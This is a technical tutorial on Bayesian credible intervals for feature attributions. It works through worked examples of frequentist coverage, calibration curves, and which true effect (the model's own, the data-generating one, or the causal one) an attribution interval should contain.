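# Calibrated credible intervals for feature attributions: what frequentist coverage means for explanations of Bayesian models

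## What does a Bayesian model say about how much a feature matters?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributes to a machine-learning model's output. A bank can use attributions to see which entries on a loan application affected a credit score, and a pathologist can use them to see which parts of a tissue slide led a network to classify it as cancer. Most attribution methods return a single number per feature. That number depends on a model fitted to limited data, and another dataset of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model with different attributions.

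A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to many functions that could have produced the data, rather than fitting only one, so every attribution also has a probability distribution. Researchers usually report that distribution as a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the probability, often 95%. The intervals are calibrated if they contain the true effect as often as that share suggests. Judging their calibration requires knowing how they are produced.

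### Three ways to score a feature

Write $f$ for a model that turns features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number. A local attribution concerns the prediction at one input, and a global attribution concerns the function as a whole. The simplest local attribution is the gradient, the slope of the function in the direction of one feature:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

An occlusion difference replaces feature $j$ with a reference value $x'_j$, such as zero or an average, and records how far the prediction falls:

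$$\phi_j = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_j, \dots, x_d)$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Here all features start at their reference values and switch one at a time to their actual values. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is the change in the prediction when $j$ switches, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

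$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their reference values.

These scores can differ even when nothing is uncertain. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and reference $(0, 0)$. The gradient and the occlusion difference for $x_1$ are both 1. The Shapley value is ½, because it averages the change in the prediction from switching $x_1$ before $x_2$, which is 0, and after $x_2$, which is 1. If the reference is $(1, 0)$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ drops to 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same product to argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. An interval for "the importance of $x_1$" therefore means little without a stated method and reference.

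### A credible interval for one coefficient

Suppose an agronomist runs a trial on 24 plots. Twelve receive one unit more fertiliser than usual ($x = 1$) and twelve receive one unit less ($x = -1$). The outcome $y$ is the harvest in tonnes above or below the average. The model is $y = \beta x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The gradient of this model is $\beta$ everywhere. At $x = 1$, with a reference of 0, the occlusion difference and the Shapley value are also $\beta$, so a distribution for $\beta$ is a distribution for all three attributions.

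The prior is the distribution of $\beta$ before the harvest. Let it be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability between about −2 and 2. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed harvests, considered as a function of $\beta$. If the plots with extra fertiliser average 1.25 tonnes above the mean and the others 1.25 below, the likelihood peaks at 1.25. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of $\beta$ after the data $D$ have come in:

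$$p(\beta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \beta)\,p(\beta)}{p(D)}$$

With normal distributions, precisions (one divided by the variance) add. The prior has precision 1 and the 24 plots contribute 24, so the posterior has precision 25 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The posterior mean is the precision-weighted average $(1 \times 0 + 24 \times 1.25)/25 = 1.2$. The 95% credible interval is $1.2 \pm 1.96 \times 0.2$, or 0.81 to 1.59.

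*Are you sure?*, a 2026 survey of uncertainty in methods that search for formulas to fit data, gives the usual reading of the interval, which is that the parameter lies within it with the stated probability, given the model and the observed data. The model matters because the posterior standard deviation of 0.2, which sets the interval's width, depends on the prior, the assumed noise level and the fertiliser doses on the 24 plots, but not on the harvests. If the real noise had been three times as large, the interval would have had the same width.

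An attribution interval like the one for $\beta$ expresses epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the function that more data can reduce. A forecast for the next plot must also allow for outcome noise, so a 95% range for a single harvest at $x = 1$ runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 tonnes. Data from a thousand more plots would make the interval for $\beta$ very narrow but leave the range for a single harvest almost as wide as before.

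### From one coefficient to any function

Few models have a coefficient that is also the attribution, but the same idea works with sampling. We draw many functions from the posterior and compute the attribution for each one. With 1,000 draws, the 25th and 975th smallest scores are the ends of a 95% credible interval.

*LUCID* (2026) follows this procedure for a measure of local feature importance, using a Bayesian model built from many small decision trees. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) follows it for the effect of a treatment on an individual. Each draw gives one prediction with the treatment and one without, and the interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the difference to the 97.5% quantile. This difference is formally an occlusion difference, with the treatment as the occluded feature. Sometimes a formula can replace the sampling. *Explaining the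 Uncertain* (2023) covers Gaussian processes, where the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal posterior. Shapley values are weighted sums of these values, so they are also jointly normal, and their covariance can be calculated.

For neural networks, attributions can vary considerably between draws. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) sampled three versions of a network that classifies faults in mains voltage. All three correctly labelled a signal that contained both flicker and a temporary voltage drop, but their attributions differed on whether the flicker, the drop or both had driven the decision.

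The distribution of attributions over all such draws is the explanation distribution. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a push-forward, a term from probability theory for what happens to a distribution when one applies a function to every draw from it. If $\tau_x(\theta)$ is the attribution at input $x$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $q$ is the distribution over parameters, then

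$$Q_x(A) = q\big(\{\theta : \tau_x(\theta) \in A\}\big)$$

The probability that the attribution falls in a range $A$ is the total probability of the parameter settings that put it there. The definition works with any ordinary attribution method, because the method doesn't have to handle probabilities itself.

For gradients, occlusion differences and Shapley values, the mean of the explanation distribution equals the explanation of the model's average prediction, because the score of an average of functions is the average of their scores. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition, which is that the method must be linear in the function and depend on the weights only through that function. Averaging the explanations saves computing effort, since explaining the average prediction directly would mean holding every sampled network in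 memory at once.

Taking absolute values, as many heatmaps do, breaks the equality. Suppose the agronomist also records the colour of the marker flag on each plot, coded 1 or −1, and the posterior for its coefficient is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The average prediction has zero slope in flag colour, so its absolute gradient is 0. Individual draws have positive and negative slopes equally often, and their absolute slopes average about 0.16. The interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the absolute slope runs from 0.006 to 0.45. Such an interval excludes zero whatever the data, because practically no draw has a slope of exactly zero. It therefore never contains the true value when flag colour has no effect.

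### Approximate posteriors

For a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the denominator of Bayes' rule, an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Researchers therefore draw from an approximate posterior, commonly using one of four methods. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass at test time and counts each resulting network as a draw. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, such as independent normals, for the member closest to the posterior. A Laplace approximation centres a normal distribution on the weights of a trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random starting point and treated as a draw.

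The choice matters, and more sampling cannot make up for a bad one. In their general framework, Chen and colleagues compare the average of a score over $S$ draws with its ideal value under the exact posterior. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap is no larger than

$$W_1(P_x, Q_x) + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

$P_x$ is the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, $W_1$ measures how far probability has to move to turn $Q_x$ into $P_x$, and $D$ is the largest possible distance between two explanations. For $\delta = 0.05$ the sampling term is about 14% of $D$ with 100 draws and 1.4% with 10,000. The $W_1$ term does not depend on $S$. (The bound holds for averages; quantiles, and hence intervals, need a separate analysis.)

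Their experiments on voltage signals show how arbitrary the posterior's width can be. The Laplace approximation gave a posterior that was too wide, so they multiplied the estimated curvature by $1.75 \times 10^{10}$, a factor they picked so that the confidence of the sampled networks agreed with validation data. Any attribution interval computed from the rescaled posterior also depends on this factor.

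### Heatmaps from low and high percentiles

The best-known use of explanation distributions is in image classification, where each pixel is a feature and the attributions form a heatmap. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method begins with the network's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation:

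$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. To turn one heatmap into a distribution, the researchers drew 100 networks by dropout and took percentiles pixel by pixel. A pixel with positive relevance at the 5th percentile has positive relevance in about 95% of the draws. In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, the ordinary heatmap marked both the castle and a lamppost in front of it. At the 5th percentile the castle stayed positive and the lamppost turned negative.

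Bykov and colleagues (2025) call the 5th-percentile map the intersection and the 95th-percentile map the union. The intersection shows what nearly all draws have in common, while the union also includes pixels that are highly relevant in only one draw in twenty. To test these maps, the researchers pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs, so that only the digit should matter to the classifier. With a deep ensemble of 100 networks, essentially all of the positive relevance in the intersection lay on the digit, compared with 94% for the average map and 77% for the union. But the intersection left much of the digit unmarked. The researchers also ranked pixels by relevance and measured how well the ranking separated digit from background. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the union scored 0.88 and the intersection 0.16. The intersection presumably scored so far below chance because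 relevance varies much more between networks on the digit than on the background, which pushes the digit's 5th percentile below the background's.

The intersection's precision also depended on the posterior approximation. Under the Laplace approximation, the share of its positive relevance that fell on the digit dropped to 78%, below the plain average's 85%. Bykov and colleagues therefore list dependence on the chosen approximation as a limitation of their method.

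Each pixel's 5th percentile can come from a different network, so the intersection need not match the heatmap of any network in the sample. Agreement between draws shows only that the networks learned to rely on the same features. In a photo collection where many of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark, the watermark stayed highly relevant even at the 5th percentile of the explanation for "horse", meaning that at least 95% of the sampled networks relied on it. That is useful for debugging the classifier, but the narrow spread is not evidence that watermarks have much to do with horses.

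Without further assumptions about the model, percentile bands carry only one guarantee, and it too concerns only the model's own draws. With 99 independent draws, the band from the 5th-smallest score to the 95th-smallest contains a hundredth draw with probability 90%. Chen and colleagues include this result in their framework but point out that it concerns the sampling mechanism and does not establish calibration. The percentiles measure how much the scores vary across the sampled networks, not how far any score is from the truth.

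### Uncertain attributions and attributed uncertainty

Other researchers use almost the same terms for a related but different problem, which is how to divide the uncertainty of a prediction among the features. For example, a doctor might want to know which measurement makes a diagnosis uncertain so that they can repeat it.

A feature's attribution can be uncertain even when the model's prediction is certain. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area in square metres and the same area in square feet. The data may determine that area adds 50,000 euros to the price, but not how that amount is split between the two columns. In one draw from the posterior, square metres contribute the full 50,000, while in another they contribute 10,000 and square feet contribute 40,000. The interval for each attribution is wide, but every draw predicts the same price, so there is no predictive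 uncertainty to divide between the features.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluate a method that does connect the two. It explains each member of an ensemble and takes the variance of a feature's attribution across members as that feature's share of the predictive uncertainty. They note that this is valid only if the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the prediction. Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from the reference to the input, meets the conditions. LIME and sampling-based versions of SHAP do not; these explainers query the model at randomly chosen inputs and so add error of their own even when the model is fixed. In the example of the flat, variances alone would still mislead, because

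$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1 + \phi_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\phi_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\phi_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1, \phi_2)$$

and the negative covariance cancels both variances exactly.

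## What does it mean for a credible interval to be calibrated?

The agronomist's 95% interval for the effect of fertiliser, 0.81 to 1.59 tonnes, expresses a degree of belief based on the model and a single trial. A sceptical colleague might instead want to know how often the agronomist's intervals are right. To find out, they would have to repeat the trial many times, compute a new interval each time and count how many contained the true effect.

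The belief and the success rate differ in what is random. In a credible interval, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains, the data and endpoints are fixed and the parameter is uncertain. In a confidence interval, the frequentist counterpart, the parameter is fixed and the endpoints change with each dataset. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) represents the two as perpendicular directions on a plane, with parameter values along one axis and datasets along the other. The percentages in the two directions need not be equal.

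### Coverage at one true effect

Frequentist coverage is the success rate written as a probability. If $A(y)$ is the interval that a procedure produces from dataset $y$, its coverage at a true effect $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{Cover}(\theta) = P\{\theta \in A(y) \mid \theta\}$$

Only the data and the resulting interval change between repetitions. The true effect, the sample size, the noise level and the whole procedure, including the prior and any approximation to the posterior, stay fixed.

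Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, plotted credible intervals for the difference in a classifier's accuracy between two demographic groups. They took the difference on the full test set as the truth and marked it with a vertical line. Then they drew 20 labelled examples at random, computed a 95% credible interval, and did this 20 times. A calibrated procedure would miss the line about once in 20 runs, although 20 runs are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from, say, 85%.

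For a simple model, coverage can be calculated exactly. Suppose an effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data provide one estimate $\hat\theta$ with standard error 1. The prior and the data have equal precision, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and the estimate, and the posterior variance is ½. The 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat\theta}{2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12} = \frac{\hat\theta}{2} \pm 1.39$$

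If the true effect is 3, the estimates average 3 but the centres of the intervals average only 1.5. An interval reaches up to 3 only when the estimate is above 3.23, which happens 41% of the time. In general, write the estimate as $\theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The interval contains $\theta$ when $|\varepsilon - \theta| \le 2.77$, so

$$\mathrm{Cover}(\theta) = \Phi(\theta + 2.77) - \Phi(\theta - 2.77)$$

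where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Coverage is 99.4% for a true effect of 0, 78% for an effect of 2 and 41% for an effect of 3. It exceeds 95% for effects within about 1.13 of zero and falls short for all others. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, plot the same model with 80% intervals and get the same shape, with coverage above 80% where the prior density is high and below 80% where it is low.

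This pattern is awkward for feature attribution because the intervals are least reliable for the features that matter most. More data reduce the prior's influence. With the agronomist's 24 plots, coverage is 95.5% for an effect of 0, 93.6% for an effect of 2 and 91.3% for an effect of 3. Large-sample theorems give conditions under which coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

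Now let the true effect change between repetitions as well. Each time, we draw an effect from the prior, simulate data from it, compute the interval and check whether it contains that effect. The success rate is the coverage averaged over the prior:

$$\int \mathrm{Cover}(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

In the example, $\varepsilon - \theta$ is now the difference between two independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The limit of 2.77 is 1.96 times that, so the interval contains $\theta$ exactly 95% of the time.

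This is no accident of the normal distribution. Imagine a huge table of simulated pairs, with a row for each true effect and a column for each dataset. The success rate in a row is the coverage at that effect, and it varies from row to row. Within a column, all the pairs share a dataset, and by Bayes' rule their true effects follow the posterior for that dataset. The interval holds 95% of the posterior, so the success rate in every column is 95%. It must then be 95% for the whole table, and the rows have to average 95% even if no single row does. In symbols,

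$$\iint \mathbf 1\{\theta \in A(y)\}\,p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,dy\,d\theta = \int \Big[\int \mathbf 1\{\theta \in A(y)\}\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta\Big]\,p(y)\,dy = 0.95$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves the same result and extends it to models with several unknowns, provided the average runs over all of them.

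The proof assumes that the true effects come from the prior, the likelihood is correct and the posterior is exact. If the effects in the example came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 instead of 1, average coverage would be 78%. Coverage can also fall when the posterior is not exact. Harris and Breheny tested the bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data and is sometimes used as a quick substitute for a posterior. Its average coverage was too low even though they had matched the coefficients to the prior, and the shortfall grew as they went from 20 features to 200. Simulation-based calibration uses the theorem to check Bayesian software. If average coverage is off when the effects do come from the prior, something is wrong with the computation.

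Many reports of good calibration concern this average. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to approximate posteriors over catalogues of stars and galaxies, and they describe its calibration as "good but not perfect". Their training and test images came from the same simulated sky survey, so the result provides little evidence about galaxies that the simulator rarely produces. Duan, Li and colleagues also expect some mismatch with real telescope images.

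An experiment in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) tested coverage both on average over the prior and at individual true parameters. It first simulated 1,000 datasets, each with a different plausible true parameter, and about 5% of the intervals missed. Coverage could still have been very poor at some of those parameters, so the experiment took 20 whose intervals had missed and simulated 1,000 new datasets for each. Between 37 and 54 of each thousand new intervals missed, so coverage was close to 95% at all 20 parameters. In the normal-prior example, about 18% of the new intervals would miss in the same test, because the true effects that were missed the first time tend to be far from zero.

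### Coverage averaged over features

A model with many features offers another kind of average. Harris and Breheny define it for $p$ features with true effects $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p$ as

$$\frac1p \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mathrm{Cover}(\theta_j)$$

This average runs over the effects that the features actually have, so it doesn't require imagining effects drawn from a prior. Harris and Breheny like its concreteness, since it concerns the $p$ intervals an analyst has just computed. They use it to defend intervals for the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero. These intervals can't have the right coverage for each coefficient, but their average coverage was approximately right in simulations with 101 coefficients.

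Coverage can also be an average over inputs. The classic case is the smoothing spline, a smooth curve fitted to noisy points. Bayesian intervals around the curve have roughly the stated coverage when averaged over the observed points, even if the true curve is much smoother than the prior implies. This is because the average posterior variance is close to the fitted curve's average squared error, and bias makes up only a modest share of that error. The intervals may be unreliable at peaks and troughs, where smoothing flattens the curve most.

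Features with large effects are the peaks of an explanation. Suppose a model has 100 features, of which 90 have no effect and 10 have an effect of 3, and each gets an interval from the normal-prior example. Average coverage is

$$0.9 \times 99.4\% + 0.1 \times 41\% \approx 94\%$$

The intervals for the ten features that matter miss their true values more often than not, even though the average coverage looks nearly perfect. Averaging over features can hide this when most effects are close to zero, so it's worth reporting coverage separately for large and small effects.

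Average coverage over features is also an expectation over datasets, so the fraction of intervals that contain their true values in a single dataset can be very different. When features are strongly correlated, their estimation errors usually occur together, and many intervals can miss in the same dataset.

### Do Bayesians need coverage?

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that a Bayesian's tools should include calculations of how a procedure performs under repetition, because frequencies make Bayesian statements testable. In a passage quoted by Little (2006) in *Calibrated Bayes*, Rubin wrote that statisticians should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". Little proposes using Bayes' rule for inference under a given model and frequentist checks to decide whether the model is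 good enough. He thinks the strict Bayesian approach has no protection against a bad model, because the posterior assumes the model is correct. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* goes further and recommends evaluating Bayesian procedures in realistic situations that are more general than the assumptions behind them.

Opponents reply that the repetitions are irrelevant. *Bayesian Learning* (2021) summarises Dennis Lindley's argument that probability measures uncertainty about parameters as well as data, so inference should use only the rules of probability. Unlike the posterior, coverage depends on data that could have occurred but didn't. Little's example of the difference is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses. The experimenter may have planned to toss it 12 times or to stop at the third head. The likelihood has the same shape under both plans, so a given prior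 leads to the same posterior. But the set of possible datasets differs, and a standard frequentist test of whether the coin is fair gives a p-value of 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second.

A procedure's high success rate can also be a poor guide to its reliability on the dataset at hand. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, describes two readings, each equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the unknown $\theta$. If the readings differ, their midpoint is exactly $\theta$. If they agree, the procedure subtracts one from their shared value, which is right half the time. The overall coverage is 75%, but anyone who has seen the readings knows whether the answer is certain or has only a 50% chance of being right. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* is harsher, arguing that physicists admire coverage because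 they mistake it for the probability that a particular interval contains the true value.

Berger nevertheless thinks that Bayesians should care about coverage. He imagines that many people use a program to compute intervals with an average reported confidence of 90%, but only 70% of the intervals contain the true value. Something would be very wrong with the program, even if it were fully Bayesian. The users work on different problems with different true values, and Berger notes that Jerzy Neyman, who developed confidence intervals, had this kind of repetition in mind rather than imaginary reruns of one experiment.

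On this view, poor coverage at a few isolated values is tolerable. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, discuss a 95% interval for a success rate estimated from 50 trials. Its coverage averaged over a small range of true rates is always close to 95%, but it drops to 88.4% when the true rate is 0.049. A "textbook frequentist" might call it an 88.4% interval, but no realistic series of problems would have a true rate of exactly 0.049 every time.

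In the normal-prior example, coverage keeps falling the further the effect is from zero, so the shortfall isn't a local dip of that kind. Whether it matters depends on how seriously one takes the prior. Under that prior, the probability of an effect larger than 3 in either direction is about 0.3%, and someone who believes this can accept 41% coverage there. Bayarri and Berger observe that Bayesians with strongly informative subjective priors are less likely to be interested in frequentist evaluations. This defence is hard to use for a neural network, where people generally choose the prior over the weights for convenience and few could say what it implies about the effect of a feature. The case for checking coverage is therefore stronger for such models than for the agronomist's. Checking it still requires someone to decide what to repeat. Gelman writes in *Bayesian Statistical Pragmatism*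 that calibration is an objective process, but choosing the events to calibrate on takes some judgment.

### Coverage without information

Suppose an analyst reports the prior as the posterior, whatever the data. In the normal-prior example, the 95% interval is then always −1.96 to 1.96. If the true effects come from the prior, 95% of them are in this range, so the procedure's prior-averaged coverage is exactly 95% even though it ignores the data. But its coverage is 100% for every effect inside the range and zero for every effect outside it.

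Requiring 95% coverage at every true effect would rule out this procedure, but not every useless one. An analyst could roll a 20-sided die and report an empty interval on a 1 and the whole number line otherwise. These intervals would contain the true effect exactly 95% of the time, whatever its value.

These procedures lack sharpness, meaning that their intervals are wide. The interval from the prior is 3.92 wide, the one from the posterior is 2.77 wide, and both have 95% coverage on average over the prior. The data therefore narrowed the interval by 1.15. With the agronomist's 24 plots, the width falls to 0.78. Sharpness is useful for comparing procedures whose coverage is already adequate, but not on its own, since any interval can be made arbitrarily narrow. Coverage reported without width doesn't show whether the intervals are informative.

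### The calibration curve

So far the nominal level has been 95%, but a posterior provides an interval for every level. A calibration curve plots the coverage of these intervals against the nominal level. If the procedure is calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal: 50% intervals contain the truth 50% of the time, and 80% intervals contain it 80% of the time. A curve below the diagonal means that the intervals contain the truth too rarely, either because they are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. A curve above it means that they are wider than necessary.

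For the normal-prior example, coverage at three points along the curve is as follows:

| True effects | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 66% | 93% | 99.4% |
| All 1 | 46% | 79% | 96% |
| All 2 | 15% | 43% | 78% |
| All 3 | 2% | 12% | 41% |
| Drawn from the prior | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 90 features at 0 and 10 at 3 | 60% | 85% | 94% |

Checking coverage at a single level is not enough. In the model with 100 features, average coverage is off by about one percentage point at 95% but by ten at 50%. The curve starts above the diagonal and crosses it before 95%, because most of the effects are smaller than the prior suggests and a few are much larger. Even when a curve lies on the diagonal, there can be opposite errors that cancel at every level, as happens when the effects come from the prior. The curve for the analyst who ignores the data is also exactly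 on the diagonal.

An estimated curve has sampling error too. With 1,000 independent datasets, the standard error of an observed coverage near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 datasets it is about 2.2, so an observed coverage of 92% would not be unusual even if the true coverage were 95%.

### Calibrated predictions

Research on explanations also uses "calibrated" to describe a model's predictions. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if about 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90% belong to the predicted class. Ordinary labelled data are enough to check this, because the check compares predictions with observed outcomes and does not involve the true effect of any feature.

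Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, apply this idea to the altered inputs that LIME and Shapley values rely on. Models often give badly calibrated probabilities for such inputs. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Their method, ReCalX, uses different constants depending on the share of features altered. For one image classifier, ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error from 0.26 to 0.31, while ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

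The explanations improved as well. On an electricity price dataset, retraining without the three features that ranked highest under ReCalX raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. But each feature still gets a single score with no interval, so there is no coverage to measure.

*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) extends Calibrated Explanations, a method that produces intervals. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method uses Venn-Abers calibration, which converts the classifier's scores into probabilities using a separate set of labelled cases. It does this twice for each new case, once assuming the answer is "no" and once assuming it is "yes", and the two resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval. One of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which until the outcome is known. For numerical outcomes, the method uses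 conformal prediction, which guarantees that intervals contain future outcomes at a chosen rate. These guarantees concern the predictions, while users see how the predicted probability and its interval change when a feature changes.

Calibrated predictions don't guarantee calibrated attributions. If 30% of borrowers default, a classifier that assigns every applicant a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated. Its gradients, occlusion differences and Shapley values are all zero, however much income or debt affects default.

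## Which true effect should the interval contain?

Calculating coverage requires specifying which true effect the interval should contain. With a machine-learning model there are several candidates, and an interval can have excellent coverage for one and zero coverage for another.

Suppose the expected outcome in the world rises by 1.0 for each unit of a feature, while a model fitted to limited data has a slope of 1.2. An explainer without access to the model's formula estimates the slope by querying the model at random inputs. Each query gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.6, because the explainer also varies the other features. The explainer averages these estimates and forms an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

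| Queries | Typical 95% interval | Contains the model's slope, 1.2 | Contains the true slope, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 to 1.49 | 95% | 73% |
| 100 | 1.08 to 1.32 | 95% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.19 to 1.21 | 95% | 0% |

These percentages are for repeated queries to the same model. If we instead refit the model to a new dataset each time, and the fitted slopes vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the intervals contain the true slope 76%, 43% and 5% of the time. In both cases, more queries lower coverage because they narrow the interval without correcting the error from the training data. The intervals that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP put around LIME and SHAP scores also measure the uncertainty from limited queries to a single trained model.

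### Four targets

The slope of 1.2 is the attribution of one fitted model, and for some purposes it is the right target. A bank that has to explain a rejection needs to know what its model did, including any mistakes. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) calls this model auditing and contrasts it with scientific inquiry, where the model is only a means of learning about the world.

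For scientific inquiry, the interval should contain the attribution of the data-generating function, which is 1.0 in the example. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define this target for two global attributions by applying the usual formulas to the true expected outcome, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, instead of a fitted model. A fitted model's score can miss the target because the learning method is biased, because another dataset would have produced another model, or because the explainer uses a finite sample of inputs. Some published error bands account only for the explainer's finite sample. Molnar and colleagues also account for variation between datasets by refitting the model on resampled data. They correct the ordinary variance estimate, which is too small because the resampled datasets overlap.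 Their intervals are centred on the average score of the refitted models, which equals the true score only if the learning method is unbiased.

A Bayesian explanation distribution also targets the data-generating function, since every posterior draw is a candidate for that function. But the model class may not include it. Suppose the expected outcome is $x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits straight lines. The line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1, and intervals for the slope shrink around 1 as data accumulate. The gradient of the data-generating function is $2x$, which is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$. The intervals therefore target the best model in the class. That is a sensible target for someone who must use a simple scorecard and wants to know what weights unlimited data would give it, but it depends on where the data lie. If $x$ is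 spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line has a slope of 2.

Anyone deciding which feature to change needs to know the causal effect of changing it. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Anyone who uses its attributions to choose medications is assuming that the medications affect patients and not only the model's output.

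Even the gradient of the data-generating function may not equal the causal effect. Suppose the severity of an infection, $y$, is unrelated to a patient's frailty, $x_1$, but both raise a symptom score, $x_2 = y + x_1$. The best prediction of severity from the two features is $y = x_2 - x_1$, so the gradient for frailty is −1. It is negative because, at a given symptom score, greater frailty means that less of the score is due to infection. Intervals around −1 could have perfect coverage for this gradient and never contain the causal effect of frailty on severity, which is zero.

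This is collider bias, a misleading association between two variables that arises when an analysis controls for their common effect. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes a version of Shapley values that removes it, but this requires causal knowledge that cannot be learned from the data. An experiment can provide some of that knowledge. If the agronomist assigned fertiliser to plots at random, the slope of the data-generating function is also the causal effect.

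The difference also matters for advice to individuals. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue, in work collected in his doctoral thesis, that such advice should help people improve their qualifications rather than game the predictor. An applicant who follows the attributions of a bank's model might get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

### Correlated features

After choosing between these targets, we must still choose which attribution to compute, and this second choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose the agronomist has records of 100 past harvests, with rainfall readings from a gauge on the farm, $x_1$, and from a neighbour's gauge, $x_2$. Both readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The expected harvest depends only on rain at the farm, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In one wet season both gauges read 2.

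The Shapley values discussed so far replace absent features with a fixed reference value. Two common alternatives average over many values instead. The marginal version draws the absent features from their overall distribution, and the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the features that are present:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

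Here $\bar S$ denotes the absent features. For a model with slopes $\beta_j$ and feature means $\mu_j$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which gives 2 for the farm's gauge and 0 for the neighbour's. The conditional version gives the neighbour's gauge credit for the information it provides about rain at the farm. If the readings are normally distributed, a reading of 2 on the neighbour's gauge implies an expected reading of 1.98 at the farm. The neighbour's gauge therefore contributes 1.98 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, for an average of 0.99.

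| Attribution of the data-generating function | Farm's gauge | Neighbour's gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.01 | 0.99 |

All of these are true effects for the same function at the same input. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 for the neighbour's gauge contains the conditional Shapley value but not the marginal one.

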